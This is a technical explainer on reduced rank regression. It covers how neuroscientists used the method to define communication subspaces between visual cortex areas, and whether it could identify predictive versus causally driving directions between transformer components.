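# Reduced rank regression and communication subspaces in trained neural networks

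## Brain areas, transformer components and linear maps between them

Reduced rank regression is a statistical method that predicts many output variables from a small number of combinations of many input variables. Neuroscientists apply it to recordings from two brain areas, such as V1 and V2 in the visual cortex, and call the combinations it finds a communication subspace. In a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, the corresponding question is which directions of one component A's activity matter for the activity of a later component B.

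No published study appears to have applied reduced rank regression between two components of one transformer. Evidence on whether it would give the right answer there has to come from the mathematics, small examples and experiments on related questions.

### Activity as geometry

A source might have three units, which could be neurons in a brain area or numbers inside a network. Their activities at any moment form a list $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3)$, which is a point in three-dimensional space. A direction is a pattern of change across the units. For example, $(1,1,0)$ means that units 1 and 2 rise by equal amounts while unit 3 doesn't change. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions, so $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ span the plane where unit 3's activity is zero. The same definitions apply to real sources, which have hundreds or thousands of units.

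Covariance describes which units vary together. Each entry of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is the average product of two units' departures from their means, and the variance along a direction $v$ of length one is $v^\top \Sigma v$. If two units each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the variance is 1.8 along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and 0.2 along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, so most of the variance comes from the two units rising and falling together.

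Now add a target with two units, $y$. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, write the linear prediction of $y$ as $W^\top x$, where $W$ has one row per source unit and one column per target unit. With the recorded moments stacked as rows of $X$ and $Y$, least squares picks the $W$ that minimises the sum of squared errors $\|Y - XW\|_F^2$, and the solution is

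$$\hat W = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y .$$

With several outputs this amounts to one ordinary regression per target unit, side by side.

Suppose the fit is $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = 2x_1 + 2x_2$. The columns of $W$ are $(1,1,0)$ and $(2,2,0)$. The second is twice the first, so both target units depend on a single combination of source units. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions through which it passes information, so $W$ has rank 1. Moving the source along $(1,-1,0)$ or $(0,0,1)$ doesn't change the prediction, and neuroscientists call such directions private.

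The singular value decomposition finds this structure in any matrix by writing it as a sum of rank-one pieces, $W = \sum_i s_i u_i v_i^\top$, each of which pairs a source direction $u_i$ with a target direction $v_i$ and a gain $s_i$. Here one piece is enough, with $u = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, $v = (1,2)/\sqrt{5}$ and $s = \sqrt{10}$. The pieces with the $r$ largest gains sum to the rank-$r$ matrix closest to $W$ in squared error. A matrix fitted to real recordings almost never has exactly low rank, because noise slightly perturbs every column. Reduced rank regression therefore fixes the maximum rank first and then finds the best fit within it.

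### What transformer components read and write

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI that interpretability researchers still use a great deal, it has 768 numbers. Every component adds its output to the stream, so the vector that enters layer $\ell$ at position $i$ is a running sum:

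$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} \Delta_c(i).$$

The first term is the learned vector for the token, and the second marks the token's position. Some newer models handle position elsewhere and lack the second term. $\Delta_c(i)$ is the vector that component $c$ adds, called its write. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) gives the sum in this form, and it holds exactly.

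*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. A component's read is what its input matrices extract from the stream, and another matrix writes the component's output back. Rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. The 768 coordinates therefore have no special status, and it makes more sense to study directions than single coordinates.

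Attention heads move information between positions. A head in GPT-2 small has query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each $64 \times 768$, and an output matrix $W_O$ of $768 \times 64$. The products $(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$ score how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one over $j$, where $j$ runs over position $i$ itself and the positions before it. The head's write is

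$$\Delta_h(i) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The query-key matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines where a head moves information from, and the output-value matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what information it moves. Both are $768 \times 768$, but Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) note in *Talking Heads* that their rank is only 64, because each maps through a 64-dimensional space. What a head writes to the residual stream therefore always lies in the same 64-dimensional subspace, whatever the text. It is a linear function of the stream when the attention weights are held fixed, but not in normal operation, because the weights also depend on the stream.

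An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. Neuron $m$ takes the dot product of the stream $x$ with its read vector $r_m$, applies a nonlinear function $g$, and adds its write vector $w_m$, scaled by the result, to the stream: $\Delta_m = g(r_m^\top x)\, w_m$. In GPT-2, $g$ leaves large positive inputs nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to almost zero. A layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer.

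Layer normalization complicates every read. Before applying a component's input matrices, the model subtracts the mean of the stream vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues show that every step except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The read is then linear up to a factor that depends on the whole vector. A large write from a third component can therefore weaken B's response to A, even if that write points in an unrelated direction.

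Some recent designs do not use the plain sum. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel streams mixed by learned matrices. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) studies them, and *mHC* (2025) presents a more stable version. In Attention Residuals, the input to a layer is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weights from a softmax over depth, according to the equation in *Depth Memory* (2026). One layer's output can therefore have a large weight in one later layer and almost none in the next. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with a blockwise version, which still uses a plain sum within each block of eight layers. GPT-2 and most other models in the interpretability literature have the ordinary stream.

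### Predictive, readable and driving directions

"A communicates with B through this subspace" can mean at least three different things, as a kitchen example shows. An extractor fan above an electric oven speeds up when its sensors detect steam, smoke or gas. For a week, someone records what the oven gives off and how fast the fan runs.

The household bakes and boils pots at the same mealtimes. Steam from the pots speeds up the fan as the smell from the oven rises, so the smell predicts the fan's speed quite well. But the fan has no smell sensor, and filling the kitchen with the scent of bread would not change its speed. Nothing burned that week, so the log shows no smoke and a regression cannot give smoke any weight, even though a burnt cake would speed up the fan at once. The gas sensor also works, but this oven has no gas to emit.

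| What the oven might give off | Predicts the fan's speed in the log | The fan has a sensor for it | The oven can change the fan with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | yes | no | no |
| Smoke | no | yes | yes |
| Gas | no | yes | no |

Predictive directions are the source directions that reduced rank regression finds on a given dataset. Finding them takes only recorded activations, and a different dataset can yield different directions. A communication subspace is spanned by such directions, and Wu and Pillow call its name misleading because the fit may reflect input that both areas receive from a third, or signals that travel from target to source. In a transformer that processes a fixed text, the second possibility is ruled out because later layers cannot affect earlier ones. The source and target may still both receive input from a third component.

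Readable directions are the directions of the residual stream to which B's input weights respond, whether or not any text uses them. They can be found by inspecting the weights, but as Wang points out, a map made from weights alone shows only which channels the weights permit, not how a particular body of text uses them. How informative readability is depends on how much of the stream the component can read. A single neuron reads one direction. A head in GPT-2 small reads at most 192 of the 768 dimensions, 64 each for queries, keys and values. An MLP layer with 3,072 neurons typically reads almost the whole stream, so we learn very little from finding that it can read a given direction.

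Driving directions are the directions in the source, A, along which an intervention changes the target, B, with everything not downstream of A held fixed. To find them, one runs the model twice on the same text, once unchanged and once with A's activation shifted from $a$ to $a + \varepsilon v$, and compares B's activations. Neither of the other kinds of evidence determines the result. B may have weights for a direction but not respond to it, because a neuron's input is in the flat part of its nonlinearity or a head gives the relevant position no attention. B may also respond to a direction it doesn't read directly, because A's write changes an intermediate component that then changes B.

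Neuroscientists have long made a similar distinction. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, define functional connectivity as statistical dependence between two neural systems and effective connectivity as the influence that one exerts over the other. *Best of both worlds* discusses structural connectivity, the physical wiring, alongside these two, and *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* adds that wiring constrains effective connectivity without determining it. These three kinds of connectivity correspond closely but not exactly to predictive, driving and readable directions. For example, neuroscientists often infer effective connectivity by fitting a causal model to recordings, whereas a driving direction is by definition identified through intervention.

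There is also evidence from language models that predicting and driving come apart, although it concerns concepts and model outputs, with no second component as the target. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, worked with truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They compared directions that detect a concept in the stream with directions that push the model towards it when added to the stream. Their candidates form a family,

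$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each of the two groups. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for covariance, and a large one leaves nearly the plain difference. Steering favoured directions closer to the plain difference than detection did, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

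The two-unit covariance from earlier suggests why. Suppose the concept raises unit 1 and leaves unit 2 unchanged, so that $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$, and the two units share noise with covariance 0.8. The best linear detector is then proportional to $(1, -0.8)$, which subtracts most of unit 2 only to cancel the shared noise. Adding that vector to the activations would lower unit 2, which the concept never does. The least-squares formula also contains an inverse covariance, which makes a similar correction. This correction recovers the true weights if the target is a linear function of the recorded source, but if source and target only share a cause, it can return a predictor like $(1, -0.8)$ even though the source has no effect on the target.

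Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly the outputs of four language models respond to small changes in the residual stream. At a given activation, the sensitivity was spread over an effective 23 to 47 directions (the medians for the four models), about one percent of the stream's dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. Linear probes, detectors trained on activations, often had little effect when used to steer. Restricting their training to the sensitive subspace improved median steering by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, and reduced detection performance by 3 percent. Directions that work for both detection and steering may therefore be fairly easy to find, but ordinary probe training does not select for them.

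### Why try a neuroscience method here

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that neuroscientists have a head start of several decades on a problem they share with researchers who study artificial networks: understanding a system of very many units built for performance and not for transparency. Artificial networks are much easier to study, because researchers have every weight and activation and can replace any activation with another. At the time of that review, researchers had recorded nearly all of an animal's neurons individually only in a small worm and the zebrafish, and the record in mice was about a million neurons at once. Cortical neurons are also noisy, unlike network activations, so many neuroscience methods are designed largely to work with few, unreliable samples.

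Researchers can read a transformer's weights and record or set any of its activations, which makes a method borrowed from neuroscience easy to run and possible to check. This access also weakens the reason for borrowing the method. Neuroscientists regress one area's activity on another's largely because they cannot read the synapses directly or set each neuron's activity at will. In a transformer, a regression is useful only if it reveals something that the weights and interventions do not already show, or reaches the same answer with less computation.

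## How neuroscientists defined and measured the communication subspace

The idea of a communication subspace comes from recordings in V1 and V2, two areas of the macaque visual cortex. In *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace*, Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) found that fluctuations in V2 are related to only a small subset of the activity patterns in V1. They proposed that brain areas might use such subspaces to route signals selectively. Semedo's doctoral thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain* (2018), presents the same analyses at greater length.

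### Two areas and a held-out group

V1 and V2 are the two largest areas of the visual cortex, with dense connections in both directions. The experimenters recorded 88 to 159 neurons in V1 and 24 to 37 in V2, in three anesthetized monkeys. They targeted the output layers of V1 and the layers of V2 that receive that output. They also chose V1 and V2 neurons with overlapping receptive fields, meaning that they responded to the same part of the visual field. Both choices made direct connections between the recorded neurons more likely.

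A screen showed drifting stripes at eight orientations, 400 times each, for 1.28 seconds at a time. Semedo counted each neuron's spikes in bins of 100 milliseconds, ten per trial, starting 160 milliseconds after the stripes appeared. Each orientation in each of five recording sessions formed its own data set, giving 40 data sets in which $X$ and $Y$ each had 4,000 rows.

Two neurons that both prefer vertical stripes become active together whenever vertical stripes appear, whether or not any signal passes between them. Semedo therefore subtracted each neuron's average response to the stimulus, separately for every time bin, and ran the regressions on the residuals, which are the fluctuations from one trial to the next under identical stimulation. When Semedo shuffled the trials, pairing V1 activity from one trial with V2 activity from another, the accuracy of the V2 predictions fell to zero.

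If V1 passes information about the stimulus to V2, the subtraction removes part of what V1 communicates. Wu and Pillow consider the step appropriate on the assumption that stimulus information reaches the output area without passing through the input area. The loss seems to have been modest for these stimuli. Semedo fitted a subspace to the residuals and used it to predict the full responses, including the stimulus component. This subspace kept 85 percent of the performance of one fitted to the full responses, compared with 16 percent for random subspaces of the same size.

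For a comparison within V1, Semedo also set aside a group of V1 neurons that matched the V2 group in size (about 22 neurons) and distribution of firing rates. Semedo then used the remaining V1 neurons to predict the V2 group and the held-out V1 group in separate regressions, repeated the random split 25 times, and averaged the results.

### Fewer dimensions between areas than within one

The V1 source neurons were about as strongly related to the V2 neurons as to the held-out V1 neurons. Pairs of neurons had an average correlation of 0.07 both across the two areas and within V1. A single V1 neuron predicted little more than one percent of a target neuron's variability, while the whole source group predicted 15.2 percent in V2 and 12.9 percent in the held-out V1 neurons, measured on data left out of the fit.

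These percentages are low, but spiking is partly random and the electrodes recorded only a small fraction of V1's neurons. In Semedo's simulations, either factor alone could limit prediction accuracy to about this level.

Semedo then used reduced rank regression, increasing the rank by one each time and measuring how well the model predicted held-out data. The number of predictive dimensions was the smallest rank whose performance came within one standard error of the best. Semedo measured the complexity of each target group on its own with factor analysis, which separates the variability that neurons share from the variability specific to each neuron. Complexity was the number of dimensions needed to explain 95 percent of the shared variability.

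| Target | Variability predicted | Predictive dimensions in the source | Dimensions of the target's own activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 15.2% | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Held-out V1 | 12.9% | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The figure of 2.2 means little on its own, because the count depends on how many trials and neurons the experimenters recorded and on details of the fit. In one of these V1–V2 sessions, Wu and Pillow found the best predictions at rank 4 with the standard method and at rank 7 when they penalized large weights. Semedo accordingly claims only that V1–V2 interactions are low-dimensional relative to those within V1.

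The comparison can support that claim because both regressions use the same source neurons and the same trials, and their targets match in size and firing rate. Limited data should therefore hide dimensions in both. V2 activity was also the more complex of the two targets, which counts against the explanation that V2 needed few source directions because its activity was simple. If every V2 neuron fluctuated identically, for instance, a single source direction would predict them all. The held-out V1 group needed nearly as many source directions as its own activity had dimensions, while V2 needed fewer than half as many as its activity had.

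Semedo checked several other ways the comparison might be unfair. The source neurons' receptive fields were closer to those of held-out V1 neurons than to those of V2 neurons, but in sessions where the two distances were similar, the count was still lower for V2 (2.6) than for held-out V1 (4.0). Removing the three best-predicted V2 neurons left the average at 2.2, which suggests that a few easily predicted neurons did not produce the result by themselves.

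Fitting each orientation separately might also make the subspace seem to have too few dimensions. Wu and Pillow note that communication can have few dimensions within each condition but many across all conditions. When Semedo fitted all eight orientations together, the number of dimensions for V2 rose to 5.2, but the number for held-out V1 also rose, to 9.7.

The held-out V1 neurons also differ from the V2 neurons in a way that is harder to remove by matching. They sit among the source neurons, on the same electrode array, and probably share many local inputs and two-way connections with them. The within-V1 result is therefore a benchmark for how many dimensions neighbouring neurons covary in, not for how many a one-way connection between them would have.

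The pattern also appeared outside the original setting, though less clearly. Semedo found it in one anesthetized monkey watching a natural movie. In two awake monkeys doing a visual task, predicting V4 activity from V1 took 0.66 dimensions on average, while predicting held-out V1 activity took 1.04. Averages can fall below one because some data sets had no usable predictive dimension. These recordings included fewer neurons, and when Semedo reduced the V1–V2 data to the same size, the gap there shrank, with V2 taking 1.16 dimensions and held-out V1 taking 1.44.

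### Which V1 directions predict V2

Semedo et al. tested whether V2 simply follows the largest fluctuations in V1. They used factor analysis to find the dimensions along which V1 neurons fluctuate together most strongly, then predicted V2 from those dominant dimensions alone. Matching the performance of a given number of predictive dimensions almost always took more dominant ones. When they predicted held-out V1 neurons instead, dominant dimensions did nearly as well as predictive ones. The V2 result is hard to explain by a general rise and fall of the whole population, which would have only one dimension and would appear among the dominant ones.

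A second test removed source activity along chosen directions and measured how well the remaining activity predicted the target. Because neurons are correlated, deleting a few coordinates can leave some of their predictive information in the others. In the earlier two-unit example, both units have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. If the target depends only on unit 1, unit 2 still predicts it after unit 1 is deleted, because the two units vary together. The combination $0.8x_1 - x_2$, however, has zero covariance with $x_1$, so it cannot linearly predict the target. Semedo kept only such combinations. In general, these are the directions $q$ for which $\bar B^\top \Sigma q = 0$, where the columns of $\bar B$ are the predictive dimensions and $\Sigma$ is the source covariance.

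Removing the V2 predictive dimensions in this way reduced the prediction of V2 to zero, as expected. It left 31 percent of the original performance for held-out V1, so V1 neurons share some activity that is private with respect to the recorded V2 neurons. Removing an equal number of the directions that best predicted held-out V1 left 24 percent of the performance for V2, so the two sets of directions overlap but differ substantially. When Semedo removed every direction that predicted V2 under any of the eight orientations, 18 percent of the performance for held-out V1 remained, so some V1 activity was private across all of them.

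The regression might also find few dimensions simply because only some neurons in V1's output layers project to V2, and the electrodes happened to record just a few of them. To check this, Semedo first looked at the regression weights, which were spread broadly over the V1 neurons rather than concentrated on a few.

Semedo then simulated such a physical bottleneck, with only 5 percent of 10,000 source neurons projecting to 30 target neurons. The regression used the activity of 100 randomly chosen source neurons. It identified an average of 15.6 predictive dimensions, compared with 15.2 when every source neuron projected. The estimate dropped to 4.6 only when Semedo also limited the map between the populations to rank 5. Limiting the number of projecting neurons is therefore not enough to produce a small number of predictive dimensions.

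In the simulation, only about five of the 100 observed neurons influenced the target, yet the regression found three times as many predictive dimensions. Neurons that didn't project to the target still helped predict it because they covaried with neurons that did. The broad spread of weights in the real data is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, since a neuron can have a substantial weight without projecting to V2.

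Some of what V1 predicts in V2 probably comes from activity shared across large parts of both areas, rather than from signals between the recorded neurons. Evidence for this also comes from five further sessions, in which the receptive fields of the V1 and V2 neurons lay 3.7 degrees of visual angle apart on average, so direct connections were much less likely. V1 activity still predicted 6 percent of V2's variability. In 29 of the 40 data sets, a single dimension was enough for this prediction, and it coincided with the dominant fluctuations in V1.

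### Attention, feedback and the direction of signals

Later studies tested whether the subspace changes with what an animal is doing. For *Attention improves information flow between neuronal populations without changing the communication subspace*, Srinath, Ruff and Cohen (2021) recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and the superior colliculus (SC), which helps control eye movements. Two monkeys watched for a change in the direction of a moving pattern. A cue indicated whether to expect the change at the location the recorded neurons responded to or on the opposite side.

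Attention to the neurons' location improved the prediction of SC from MT and of MT from SC, but did not significantly change prediction within each area. The number of predictive dimensions from MT to SC stayed about the same, at 1.8 with attention there and 1.75 with attention elsewhere. Within each area, the number was between 3.6 and 4 in both conditions.

A constant number of dimensions does not fully establish the title's claim, because two subspaces can have the same number of dimensions and point in different directions. Srinath and colleagues used models fitted under one attention condition to predict activity under the other. Models within an area did almost as well as before, but models between areas lost accuracy. They suggest that a fixed nonlinear relationship between areas could produce this result when analyzed with a linear method, but their data do not rule out a change in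 the subspace.

Srinath and colleagues define communication functionally, as shared variability from trial to trial. Under this definition, good prediction in both directions between MT and SC is unsurprising. Successful prediction of SC from MT is therefore not enough to establish which area influenced the other.

Researchers can use timing to find out which area leads. Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022), in *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity*, compared activity in two areas at a range of time lags. They replaced reduced rank regression with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pairs of directions, one in each area, that are most correlated. This method treats the areas symmetrically, so researchers don't have to choose one as the source.

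Shortly after the stimulus appeared, V1 activity correlated best with V2 activity about 3 milliseconds later, as one would expect if V1 was driving V2. After the stimulus disappeared, the correlation was strongest when V2 led. In awake monkeys, the correlation between V1 and V4 showed a similar switch while the stimulus was still on the screen. The directions involved also changed. In the period without a stimulus, the directions that Semedo and colleagues identified soon after stimulus onset captured only 36 percent as much V1–V2 correlation as directions fitted to that period.

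These results make the 2019 study harder to interpret, because it did not vary the time lag. Its 100-millisecond bins were far longer than the delay between the areas, so V1 activity and the V2 activity it caused usually fell in the same bin, as did V2 activity and the V1 activity it caused. Its one-second window also extended well beyond the early period in which V1 led, and the 2022 analysis of V1 and V2 shows a nearly even balance between the two directions late in the stimulus. The original communication subspace probably reflects a mixture of signals in both directions.

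*Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* describes a circuit model in which V2 feeds back to V1, yet interactions between the two areas still have fewer dimensions than those within V1. This is another reason not to infer one-way transmission from a low number of dimensions between areas.

### What it takes to get from predictive to driving

Semedo was interested in the subspace mainly as a possible causal mechanism for routing signals. If two downstream areas respond to different directions of V1 activity, then V1 can send a signal to one without sending it to the other. The brain could also quickly change which signals get through by shifting V1 activity into or out of a subspace, without changing the connections. The proposal works only if the directions that predict a target area's activity also drive it.

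Semedo's thesis does not always distinguish predicting V2 activity from driving it. Its introduction concludes that the dominant V1 patterns are "not the most effective at driving V2", although the analysis showed only that they are not the most predictive. Semedo did not perturb V1 to test the causal claim, but did predict that the effects of artificial stimulation would spread to another area according to how well the stimulated pattern aligned with the subspace.

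Wu and Pillow object to the name because regression alone cannot establish the direction of signal flow, and that objection applies here. Their tutorial describes private dimensions as patterns that do not affect the output population, but this describes their model, which assumes that the source acts on the target.

Let $B$ be the true effect of source on target, so that shifting the source by $\delta v$ shifts the target by $\delta B^\top v$, and let $e$ stand for everything else that affects the target. Then $y = B^\top x + e$ once the means are removed, and with unlimited data, least squares returns

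$$W = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y) = B + \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, e).$$

The fitted weights equal the true effects when the last term is zero. In that case, reduced rank regression also recovers the driving directions if the chosen rank equals the rank of $B$. Inferring that predictive directions are driving directions requires four assumptions.

1. The target is a linear function of the source plus noise. Otherwise no single matrix $B$ describes the effect of a shift, which may depend on its size and on the activity already present. Studying small fluctuations around the response to one stimulus was Semedo's way of making this premise more plausible.

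2. The noise is unrelated to the source. It may be large. Some 85 percent of V2's variability was left unpredicted, and if all of that were independent randomness in V2's own spiking, it would make the estimate of $B$ less precise without pulling it in any particular direction.

3. Source activity varies in every direction. If it never varies along some direction, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and many different matrices predict the recorded data equally well. The smoke in the kitchen example was a case of this kind.

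4. No other route or shared input links the two. A third area that feeds both will make $x$ and $e$ covary, and so will signals from target to source. Unrecorded source neurons can do the same if they project to the target and covary with recorded ones, as in the bottleneck simulation. A path that runs from the source through a third area to the target is less harmful. It leaves the inference to driving intact but undermines any claim that the connection is direct.

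If premise 4 is false, premise 2 is usually false too, because the equation puts every outside influence into $e$. The two premises are still worth separating because different evidence supports them. Random spiking in individual V2 neurons gives some reason to accept premise 2 for the part of $e$ that comes from that spiking, but premise 4 is a claim about the wiring of the whole brain.

The recorded data can partly test premises 1 and 3, by showing curvature in the relationship or directions with no variance. They can't test premise 2 this way, because least squares chooses $W$ so that the leftover errors have exactly zero covariance with the source in the data used for the fit, whether or not the true $e$ is related to $x$. Evidence about premise 2 has to come from elsewhere, such as time lags, anatomy, or experiments that silence or stimulate the source.

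## What reduced rank regression computes

Reduced rank regression links the separate regressions for the target units by limiting the rank of the whole weight matrix. It minimizes the same squared error as ordinary least squares, but only over matrices of rank at most $r$:

$$\min_{\mathrm{rank}(W)\le r}\ \|Y - XW\|_F^2 .$$

Each column of $X$ and $Y$ has a mean of zero, so the regression fits fluctuations around the average activity. With $m$ source units and $n$ target units, any $m \times n$ matrix $W$ of rank $r$ factors as $W = UV^\top$, where $U$ is $m \times r$ and $V$ is $n \times r$. The regression first reduces the source activity $x$ to $r$ numbers, $U^\top x$, then predicts the activity of every target unit as a weighted sum of those same numbers.

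Anderson (1951), in *Estimating Linear Restrictions on Regression Coefficients for Multivariate Normal Distributions*, derived maximum likelihood estimates for regressions of this kind, assuming normally distributed target variables. If $n$ target units depend on the source through a matrix of rank $r$, then $n - r$ independent combinations of target units do not depend on the source at all. Anderson estimated these combinations. Izenman (1975), in *Reduced-rank regression for the multivariate linear model*, gave the method its name and related it to principal components and canonical correlations. Wu and Pillow point out that, whatever the noise distribution, no linear map of the same rank has a lower squared error on the data used for the fit than the one this method finds.

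### The solution in three steps

The rank limit might seem to call for a difficult search, but the solution has a closed form.

1. Compute the ordinary least-squares weights $\hat W = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$ and the fitted values $\hat Y = X\hat W$.
2. Find the principal components of the fitted values. These are perpendicular directions in the target's space, ordered by how much the fitted values vary along them. They are the eigenvectors of $\hat Y^\top \hat Y$, and the first $r$ form the columns of a matrix $V_r$.
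3. Project the weights onto those directions: $\hat W_r = \hat W V_r V_r^\top$.

To see why this works, split the error of any candidate $W$ into two parts:

$$\|Y - XW\|_F^2 = \|Y - \hat Y\|_F^2 + \|\hat Y - XW\|_F^2 .$$

The cross term is zero because the least-squares residuals $Y - \hat Y$ have zero covariance with every source unit, and $\hat Y - XW$ is a linear combination of source units. The first part does not involve $W$, so no linear map from this source can reduce it. The second part is the distance between the fitted values and $XW$, which has rank at most $r$.

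The problem is now to find the rank-$r$ matrix closest to $\hat Y$, and the singular value decomposition solves it. Keeping the $r$ components of $\hat Y$ with the largest singular values gives $\hat Y V_r V_r^\top$. That matrix equals $X(\hat W V_r V_r^\top)$, so the weights from step 3 produce the best rank-$r$ approximation.

The same argument also gives the error. Let $c_1 \ge c_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of $\hat W^\top \Sigma \hat W$, the covariance matrix of the fitted values. Each $c_j$ is the communicated variance of one dimension, which is the target variance that dimension accounts for. The mean squared error at rank $r$ is the total variance of the target minus $c_1 + \dots + c_r$. *Assessing Dimensionality in Multivariate Regression* (Izenman, 1979) states this formula in a more general form. Raising the rank by one adds a dimension without changing the earlier ones, so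 one eigendecomposition gives the solutions for all ranks. Choosing the rank is a separate problem, which noise makes much harder.

### Which directions belong to the source

The eigenvectors in step 2 are directions in the target, with one entry per target unit. The source directions are the columns of $U = \hat W V_r$, which have one entry per source unit. These columns span the communication subspace, and source directions perpendicular to all of them are private.

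The individual columns of $U$ and $V$ have less meaning than the subspaces they span. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $L$, replacing $U$ with $UL$ and $V$ with $VL^{-\top}$ leaves $UV^\top$ unchanged. For example, a two-dimensional channel that carries the signals $z_1$ and $z_2$ can also be described as carrying $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$, so choosing specific axes requires a convention. The three steps above give perpendicular target axes and uncorrelated signals $U^\top x$. The singular value decomposition of $\hat W_r$ instead gives perpendicular axes in both source and target, but the signals may be correlated. The two conventions generally give different axes within the same subspaces.

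The axes from the three steps are useful in practice because the first $k$ of them span the best subspace of dimension $k$. But what a label such as "the second communication dimension" refers to depends on the convention for choosing axes as well as on the data. The subspace is unique only if $c_r$ is larger than $c_{r+1}$ and the source covariance is invertible.

### Gain, variance and correlation

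A researcher could also look for a low-dimensional channel by truncating the fitted weights, by keeping the largest fluctuations in the source, or by finding the strongest correlations. A small example shows how these methods differ. Suppose the source has two uncorrelated units, with variances 1 and 9, and the target follows it without noise:

$$y_1 = 2x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 .$$

If only one dimension is allowed, truncating the weight matrix keeps $x_1$, because $x_1$ has a gain of 2 and $x_2$ has a gain of 1. Reduced rank regression keeps $x_2$, because it accounts for more of the target variance. The variance of $y_1$ is $2^2 \times 1 = 4$ and the variance of $y_2$ is $1^2 \times 9 = 9$, so keeping $x_1$ accounts for 4 of the 13 units of target variance, while keeping $x_2$ accounts for 9.

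Wu and Pillow use the same two-to-one gains and nine-to-one variances in an illustration and show that the two methods still disagree after a 15-degree rotation of the weights. They also show that the methods must agree when the source has equal variance in every direction.

If the variances are instead 1 and 3, the communicated variances become 4 and 3, and reduced rank regression switches to $x_1$. Principal components regression chooses the source directions with the largest variance before it uses any target data, so it still keeps $x_2$.

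Canonical correlation analysis cannot rank one source-target pair above the other in either case. Each target unit is an exact multiple of one source unit, so both correlations are 1.

| Source variances | Communicated variances | Truncated weights | Principal components regression | Reduced rank regression | Canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 4 and 9 | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_2$ | tie |
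| 1 and 3 | 4 and 3 | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | tie |

Truncation selects directions by gain, while principal components regression uses only source variance. Reduced rank regression ranks directions by communicated variance, which in this example is the squared gain times the source variance. A direction with a strong effect on the target can therefore rank low if the source varies little along it. If the source doesn't vary along it at all, its communicated variance is zero, as with the smoke in the kitchen example.

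Correlated source units can cause reduced rank regression to miss a direction in the same way. *Reduced Rank Ridge Regression and Its Kernel Extensions* (Mukherjee and Zhu, 2011) gives an example with two source variables, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.95. Two target variables depend on them as $y_1 = x_1 + 3x_2$ and $y_2 = 3x_1 + x_2$, plus noise of variance 0.25. The map from source to target has gain 4 along the sum direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and gain 2 along the difference direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The source variances along these directions are 1.95 and 0.05, so the communicated variances are 31.2 and 0.2. Because the second is below the noise variance, Mukherjee and Zhu conclude that reduced rank regression would select rank 1 even though the true map has rank 2.

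The difference between truncating weights and fitting outputs also matters when engineers save memory by replacing a transformer's weight matrices with low-rank ones. Direct truncation ignores the activations that enter each matrix, and Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Swift-SVD* that it degrades performance significantly. They instead minimize $\|XW - XW_k\|_F$, where $X$ holds activations from real text and $W_k$ is the low-rank replacement. The solution is $WV_kV_k^\top$, where the columns of $V_k$ are the top $k$ right singular vectors of $XW$. This is reduced rank regression with the original matrix's output, $XW$, as a noiseless target.

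In that work the source and target are the input and output of one known matrix, so the results do not establish that the method finds channels between components. The results also suggest that squared error can be a misleading measure of importance. Qi and colleagues found that the layers most important to the whole model tended to have outputs concentrated in fewer dimensions, which makes those layers the easiest to approximate with low squared error.

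Wu and Pillow propose an index for how far communication follows the largest fluctuations in the source. It starts from the total communicated variance, $\mathrm{tr}(W^\top \Sigma W)$, and compares it with the largest and smallest totals that the same gains could produce if the weights were rotated relative to the source:

$$\alpha_{\text{in}} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{smallest}}{\text{largest} - \text{smallest}} .$$

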